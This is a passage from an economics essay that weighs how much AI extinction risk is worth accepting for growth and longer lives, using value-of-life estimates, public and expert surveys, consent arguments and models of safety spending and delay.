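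Bommier and Villeneuve (2008), in *Risk Aversion and the Value of Risk to Life*, relax another assumption of the standard model, that people don't mind risk in the length of their lives. They allow for people who would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, and find that current practice gives too little weight to protecting the young. Correcting this lowers the extinction risk worth accepting, since extinction would kill the young along with everyone else. The reduction is largest when the main benefit of AI is longer life.

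### Exaggerating small risks

In experiments with money, people tend to exaggerate small probabilities and play down large ones, a pattern economists call probability weighting. If workers react to a risk of 1 in 10,000 as though it were 2 in 10,000, the v estimated from their wages will be 6 when the true value is 3. With γ = 2, a planner who uses the true probabilities should then accept a 25% risk instead of 14%.

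The distortions in experiments can be much larger. A common formula, proposed by the economist Drazen Prelec, is

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^0.65)

where w(p) is the weight that people give to a probability p. It turns a 14% risk into about 21% and a risk of 1 in 10,000 into 1.4%. Near 1 in 10,000, the weight rises about 43 times as fast as the risk itself. Wages that suggest a v of 6 would then come from workers whose true v is 0.14, far below the minimum of 1 that Rosen's argument implies. Workers therefore probably don't distort the dangers of their jobs this much. Some may do the opposite and assume that accidents happen to other people, in which case the true v is higher than wages suggest and the threshold is lower.

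The threshold also depends on whether probability weighting is a mistake or a preference. A planner who considers it a mistake corrects v and then uses the true extinction risk. One who considers it a preference also corrects v, but must then weight the extinction risk. If people treat small risks as twice their actual size and large ones as 1.5 times, her threshold is 16.7%, much closer to the original 14.3% than to the 25% that comes from correcting v alone.

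### Asking patients

Health economists have a method, the standard gamble, that measures the threshold's ratio directly. An interviewer asks a patient to imagine a treatment that either restores full health for the rest of her life or kills her at once, and varies the risk of death until she can't choose between the treatment and living with her illness. At that risk, p*,

p* = 1 − u(ill)/u(healthy)

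This is the formula for the risk threshold, with illness in place of life today and health in place of abundance. Someone who would accept at most a 10% risk of death rates life with her illness at 90% of a healthy life. The calculation doesn't need the VSL or γ.

Answers depend heavily on the illness, and many patients refuse to take any risk. In a study from the 1980s, Mark Thompson found that people with rheumatoid arthritis would on average accept about a 27% risk of death for a cure. Taken literally, this means a cure would make their lives 1.37 times as good. With γ = 2 and v = 6, Jones's model implies that unlimited wealth would make the average American's life only 1.17 times as good.

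The standard gamble has known biases, most of which make the acceptable risk look too low. Patients may exaggerate a small chance that the treatment kills them. They also tend to judge outcomes against their present state and to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. The method usually gives a higher rating to life with an illness than the time trade-off, which asks how many years patients would give up for a cure. Hypothetical questions might instead lead people to accept more risk than they would before a real operation.

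A standard gamble about abundance would be harder to answer. Many patients remember being healthy, but nobody can remember being rich beyond any limit.

### Asking the public

In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, Noetel (2026) reports that he and his colleagues surveyed 933 Australians about a gamble of this kind. Half refused even a 1% risk of catastrophe from AI in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

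If these people cared only about their own expected wellbeing, their refusal would mean the offer improved their lives by no more than about 1%. But someone with 40 years left who valued every year equally should accept a risk of up to 33% for the extra 20 years alone. Distrust may explain part of the difference, since only 23% of respondents trusted technology companies to make AI safe. Respondents may also think it wrong to gamble with other people's lives. The question was about catastrophic risk, which can include disasters short of extinction, so people would presumably be at least as cautious about extinction.

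Noetel also reports that 80% of respondents supported delaying advanced AI by 10 years if this cut the catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported delays of up to 50 years. Jones's planner would also accept the 10-year delay at all five values of v, if the catastrophe is extinction, AI brings 10% growth but no gain in life expectancy, and γ is 2. She would accept a 50-year delay for the same reduction in risk if v is 6, but not if it is 4.5. In Bostrom's undiscounted model, by contrast, the 10-year delay would lower life expectancy from about 1,330 years to 1,090, because so many people would die while waiting.

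The strictest answers came from a question about safety standards. About 94% of respondents expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is 1 in 30 million per flight. With γ = 2, a planner would need a v of 30 million to set her threshold that low. People probably weren't weighing costs and benefits when they answered, so their answers are weak evidence of the risk they would accept for a large reward.

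Other polls measure how likely people think extinction is, or how they feel about AI, but not what level of risk they would accept. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, two-thirds of American adults worried that AI was likely to cause significant harm to humanity without proper safeguards. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6% named it as one of their two most important issues. This suggests that people who believe in a danger may do little about it, so people may act less firmly than their refusals in the Australian survey imply.

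### When everyone dies at once

As Jones notes, many people consider a 10% chance that everyone dies worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, although his planner treats them alike. We can add such a feeling to the simple formula. If extinction is z times as bad as the sum of everyone's deaths, the threshold is

δ* = 1 / (1 + (γ−1)zv)

Making extinction twice as bad therefore has the same effect as doubling v. With v = 6 and γ = 2, this lowers the threshold from 14.3% to 7.7%, and making extinction ten times as bad lowers the threshold to 1.6%.

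Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, give a reason for z to be above 1. A purely selfish person has no reason to distinguish her own death from human extinction. Someone who also cares about her descendants does, because her family can continue after her death but not after an extinction. In their model, a selfish person discounts the future at her own death rate plus the yearly extinction risk, while a family in which births exactly replace deaths discounts it at the extinction risk alone.

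The same model also has an opposing effect, because once people acknowledge a yearly risk of extinction, they become less patient and have less incentive to invest in preventing it. In Jones's second model, less patience raises the threshold when γ is above 1 and AI doesn't lengthen lives.

Whether the public shares this view of extinction depends on how people imagine the future. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, but expected most people to disagree. In a study by Schubert, Caviola and Faber, people did not generally find extinction uniquely bad, partly because they focused on the immediate deaths and suffering. They did find it uniquely bad when it meant losing a utopian future. People who expect AI to bring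 abundance may therefore be especially likely to consider extinction worse than the deaths it causes, which would lower the risk they would accept.

Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, whose work Jones cites, used the VSL to express the lives lost in a catastrophe as an equivalent fall in consumption. They estimated that avoiding major pandemics would be worth 10% or more of annual consumption. In Jones's model, with v = 6 and γ = 2, the death of 10% of the population is as bad as a permanent 37.5% fall in everyone's consumption. This conversion doesn't change the extinction risk worth accepting, because it counts deaths one by one and gives extinction no extra weight.

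### Preferences and consent

Olle Häggström objects to calculating acceptable risks from expected wellbeing at all. In *Full speed ahead!*, he criticizes Bostrom's model for considering mostly how well people's lives go and ignoring what they want. Many people, for example, care about future generations, whom Bostrom's analysis leaves out. Häggström thinks the average person, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse would be worth taking to live to 1,000, would reject the question rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%.

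Häggström calls it a kind of paternalism to reply that people are confused and would agree with the model on reflection. He doesn't reject all paternalism, but he objects to exposing people to a 95% risk of death in exchange for a longer life they never asked for. He wants informed consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Requiring it from everyone would amount to a ban, so he asks for a solid majority of the world's population.

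If people voted on the risk, the deciding voter's threshold would replace the planner's average. Half of the Australians refused a 1% risk, so the median threshold for that offer was at most about 1%, and a two-thirds majority would probably require a lower one. The same people might answer differently if the offer were larger or they trusted the companies more, and Australians are richer than most of the world. But on this evidence a consent rule would lower the threshold far more than any change in v from 2 to 10.

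Consent is harder to apply when refusing a technology also leads to deaths. A healthy majority could vote to delay a technology that would have saved people who are dying now, and the dying wouldn't have consented to the delay either. Häggström's rule protects people from risks that others impose on them, but it doesn't count the deaths that continue without AI as the result of anyone's decision.

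## Uncertainty about the value of life, and comparison with estimates of the risk

The evidence on the VSL leaves a planner unsure whether v, the value of being alive, is 2 or 10. If she decides by averaging the risk thresholds for the two values, she will be too willing to gamble, because going ahead does more harm if v is 10 than good if v is 2.

### Averaging over v

In Jones's second model with γ = 2 and a jump to infinite consumption, each person now alive has total wellbeing of 50v + 25 without AI and 50v + 50 with it, measured in years of today's consumption. If v is 2, the totals are 125 and 150, and the threshold is 16.7%. If v is 10, they are 525 and 550, and the threshold is 4.5%. The average of the two thresholds is 10.6%.

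Suppose the planner thinks v is equally likely to be 2 or 10, and the extinction risk is 10%, just under the average of the two thresholds. If v is 2, using the AI gives an expected 0.9 × 150 = 135, a gain of 10. If v is 10, it gives 0.9 × 550 = 495, a loss of 30. On average she loses 10 years of consumption per person, so a 10% risk is too high. The correct threshold is 1 − 325/350 = 7.1%, where 325 and 350 are the average totals without and with the AI.

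Those averages equal the totals for v = 6, halfway between 2 and 10. When γ is fixed, wellbeing is linear in v both with and without AI, so average wellbeing equals wellbeing at the average v. The planner can therefore use the average v in the formula. This also works when growth is gradual, when AI lengthens lives, and when she is choosing how long to run the AI.

Averaging v and averaging the thresholds give similar results when the range of v is narrow. If v is equally likely to be 4.5 or 6 and AI brings 10% growth, both methods give a threshold of about 5.5%. If all five values in the grid are equally likely, the average v is 5.1 and the correct threshold is 5.6%, whereas averaging the thresholds gives 6.9%.

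The threshold depends on the average v, so an unlikely but very high v can lower it substantially. Growiec and Prettner's choice of zero point implied a v of about 430 when γ is 1.5. If a planner is 99% sure that v is 6 and gives 430 a 1% chance, her average v is 10.2, and her threshold for the jump falls from 16.7% to 10.9%. She may reasonably give 430 no weight, but she has to make that judgment before she averages.

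### The choice of unit

The 7.1% threshold depends on measuring wellbeing in years of today's consumption. If the planner instead gives a year of life today the same worth whether v is 2 or 10, and is uncertain about how much money adds to life, the threshold in the same example is 11.5%. If she gives a year of life in abundance the same worth in both cases, the threshold is 10.6%, which is exactly the average threshold she was warned against using.

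Consumption is the natural unit for v because VSL studies disagree about how many dollars a life is worth. When γ is fixed, it does not matter whose dollars serve as the unit, since a dollar to a poor person is worth the same multiple of a dollar to a rich person at every v. The choice does matter if γ is uncertain, because that multiple depends on γ.

Suppose v is 6, AI brings 10% growth, and γ is equally likely to be 1 or 3. The risk threshold is 36.4% if γ is 1 and 1.9% if γ is 3. Using the average γ of 2 gives a threshold of 4.9%, but averaging wellbeing across the two cases gives 23.6%, because the gains under logarithmic utility (γ = 1) are large enough to dominate the average.

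The 23.6% threshold uses the value of an extra dollar to an average American as its unit. The threshold is 32% if the unit is the value of a dollar to someone who consumes half as much, and 12% if it is the value to someone who consumes twice as much. Wage data can't show which unit is right. If AI brings infinite consumption, any nonzero probability that γ is 1 or less raises the threshold to 100%. Averaging over v is therefore safe enough, but a planner who is unsure about γ does better to look at the threshold for each γ separately.

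### What researchers think the risk is

In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question, the 1,321 people who answered this version of it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The survey randomly assigned respondents one of three versions, one of which asked only about the next hundred years. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by the group that runs the survey, reports that each version had a median of 5% or 10%. Depending on the wording, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

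The latest edition of the survey appeared in September 2026, but its 1,580 respondents answered in December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial outlet Portfolio, reports that the median for the general question rose from 5% to 10%, with a mean of 18.3%. About a quarter of respondents gave 25% or more. Only 10% of the invited researchers replied, and the survey probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, who now publish less.

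A planner uncertain about the risk should use its average, just as she uses the average v, because expected wellbeing falls linearly as the risk rises. If she thinks each respondent equally likely to be right, she should use the mean of their answers, about 18%, rather than the median. A few answers near 100% raise the mean a lot, and she may have good reason to trust some respondents less.

The survey question also doesn't quite match the threshold. It counts permanent disempowerment, which people might survive. Suppose half the combined risk is of an outcome in which people live as well as they would have without AI. With v = 6, γ = 2 and 10% growth, the planner's threshold for the combined risk is then 9.3%, compared with 4.9% for extinction alone. But the question also covers futures in which nobody builds such a powerful AI. A researcher who answers 10% and thinks there is an even chance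 that it never arrives must believe the risk is 20% if it does.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that its median expert gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI advances rapidly by 2030. The report defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of people within five years, so the median estimate for extinction must be 10% or less.

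Individual researchers have given higher figures over shorter periods. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, as putting extinction within a decade above 10%. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, mentions estimates of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, if governments and companies do nothing to slow AI down. People with alarming estimates are more likely to be quoted, so these figures are better evidence of the range of opinion than of where most of it lies. In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, calls 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate"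 but adds that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

AI systems give similar estimates. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models the survey question and found a median answer of 10.0%, with 90% of the answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models presumably learned from many of the same texts, including reports of these surveys, so their agreement adds almost no independent evidence.

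### Where the decision changes

The next table gives the value of v below which the planner uses the AI, for risks of 5%, 10% and 18%. It uses Jones's second model with his growth and discount rates.

| Assumptions | Risk of 5% | Risk of 10% | Risk of 18% |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1, 10% growth | 75 | 35 | 17 |
| γ = 1.5, 10% growth | 13.8 | 6.2 | 2.8 |
| γ = 2, 10% growth | 5.8 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| γ = 2, jump to infinite consumption | 9.0 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
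| γ = 3, 10% growth | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| γ = 2, 10% growth, death rate halved | any v | any v | any v |

With γ = 2, 10% growth and no gain in life expectancy, the planner accepts a 5% risk if v is 4.5 but refuses it if v is 6, the two best-supported values. The dividing line corresponds to a VSL of $13.1 million with consumption of $56,000, almost the same as DOT's $13.2 million for 2023. She accepts a 10% risk only if v is 2, and she refuses an 18% risk at all five values. The wording of the survey question, which moved the median from 5% to 10%, therefore matters about as much as the whole dispute over the VSL.

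With logarithmic utility, or with a halved death rate, she goes ahead at every value of v in the grid and at all three risks. With γ = 3 she always refuses, though only barely if v is 2 and the risk is 5%. With γ = 1.5, the decision depends on v at risks of 10% and 18% but not at 5%.

Some people have compared the risk with their own limit, without using a model. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports that a majority of the national security professionals surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to maintain American leadership in AI. The question concerned national advantage and included disasters short of extinction, so the answers don't test Jones's thresholds. But they suggest that many professionals who are used to weighing large risks would not go ahead on present terms.

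### How much to spend on safety

In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that people will develop AI anyway and asks how much they should spend to make it safer. Here too, a higher v means the planner should be more cautious, in this case by spending more. Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

At a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. But in Jones's baseline, which has a 1% chance of extinction ten years from now, money can eliminate at most half of the risk, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. He sets γ at 2 and gives future generations no weight. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. That share falls to 8.3% with a VSL of $5 million and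 rises to 20.2% with $15 million.

Solving his equation for the usual values of v gives spending of 7.0% of GDP for v = 2, 11.5% for 3, 15.8% for 4.5, 18.9% for 6 and 24.3% for 10. Even the lowest figure is about $2 trillion a year for the United States. The amounts differ by a factor of more than three, but all are far more than anyone spends now. The first dollars are worth spending whenever v is above about 1.1, which corresponds to a VSL of $2.4 million. Of the VSL estimates considered earlier, only the soldiers' is clearly below that.

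Doubts about whether the money would work weaken the advice more. In the baseline, the best amount to spend falls to zero if money can eliminate only a tenth of the risk, or if the risk is 0.1%. Jones ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk from 0% to 2%, the share of it that spending could remove from none to all, the VSL from $5 million to $15 million, the effectiveness of spending, and the time available. The best amount was zero in a third of them and at least 1% of GDP in 65%.

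The average across the simulations was 8.1% of GDP, but this averages the best choices of planners who each know their own circumstances. A single planner who doesn't know hers should spend more. The benefit of spending is proportional to the risk, the removable share and the VSL, so if these are independent she can use the average of each, which again gives 15.8%. Adding Jones's range for the effectiveness of spending lowers her best amount to about 12%. Averaging the best choices therefore leads to too little spending on safety, just as it earlier led to too much use of AI.

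Joshua Gans argues in *i think we will be ok* that the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its development dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. If he is right about the method, reducing the risk mostly means giving up growth, so the planner still has to decide how much risk to accept for the sake of growth.

### What governments pay to stop asteroids

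The economist Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, tested Jones's figures against spending on another danger that could kill everyone. Since 2015, NASA has funded efforts to find and deflect asteroids, including a 2022 mission that changed the path of a harmless one. Chevalier puts the cost at a generous $3 billion. She estimates the yearly risk of an impact that destroys the United States or a large part of it at 2.4 in a million, and guesses that the program halved it, a reduction of 12 in a million over ten years.

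For 340 million Americans, this means about 4,100 fewer expected deaths, at roughly $0.75 million each. Jones's comparable figure is $7.5 million, which is a $10 million value of a statistical life scaled down because the danger is ten years away. Chevalier notes that the implied value would be higher if the deflection technology has diminishing returns, or if she included the continuing cost of watching the sky. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and most other countries spend almost nothing.

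Taken at face value, $0.75 million implies a v of about 0.45, well below the minimum of 1 in Rosen's argument. That is hard to believe as a measure of what Americans want, especially since 60% of those in a survey Chevalier cites thought asteroid defense should be NASA's highest priority. She suggests that people may mind extinction less than the sum of individual deaths, or that they have trouble judging tiny probabilities and so put little pressure on politicians. Each government is also tempted to leave the bill to others, because it can't keep the benefits of deflecting an asteroid to itself.

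Her figure undermines Jones's advice at his baseline risk, where it makes the best amount to spend zero, but not at the risks that researchers report. With a 5% risk and Jones's other assumptions unchanged, even $0.75 million per life justifies spending about 8% of GDP a year, and with a 10% risk about 16%. Jones told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that a 1% probability is enough to warrant "economically large" action.

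### Waiting for the risk to fall

Even if the risk is below a planner's threshold, she might do better to wait. Jones acknowledges that his thresholds apply only once waiting can't lower the risk any further. Until then, she should compare using the AI now with using a safer version later.

Suppose the risk is 5%, v is 6 and γ is 2, and AI would bring infinite consumption at once. Using it now gives an expected flow utility of 0.95 × 7 = 6.65 a year, compared with 6 without it, so a year's delay costs her 0.65. Total wellbeing in abundance is 7/0.02 = 350, so each percentage point taken off the risk is worth 3.5. She should wait if a year's delay lowers the risk by more than 0.65/3.5, or about 0.19 percentage points. In general, she should wait if the yearly fall in the risk exceeds

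D × (δ* − δ)

where D is the effective discount rate, 2%, and δ* is the threshold from the simple formula, here 14.3%.

For waiting a year to be worthwhile, the risk must fall by 0.57 percentage points if v is 2, 0.26 if v is 4.5 and 0.08 if v is 10. If safety work reduced the risk by a tenth in a year, from 5% to 4.5%, she would wait only if v is 4.5 or 10. But if using the AI now were her only chance, she would take a 5% risk if v is 2 or 4.5, though not if v is 10.

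Waiting is harder to justify if AI would also halve the death rate. The risk would then have to fall by 0.61 points a year for waiting to be worthwhile if v is 6, and by 0.54 to 0.90 points a year across the five values of v. A fall of half a point would no longer be enough at any of these values, though it would come close if v is 10.

The comparison also assumes that other people wait. Chevalier warns that if the United States restrains its own AI development, countries that need the economic benefits more may take greater risks, which would undo part of the gain in safety.
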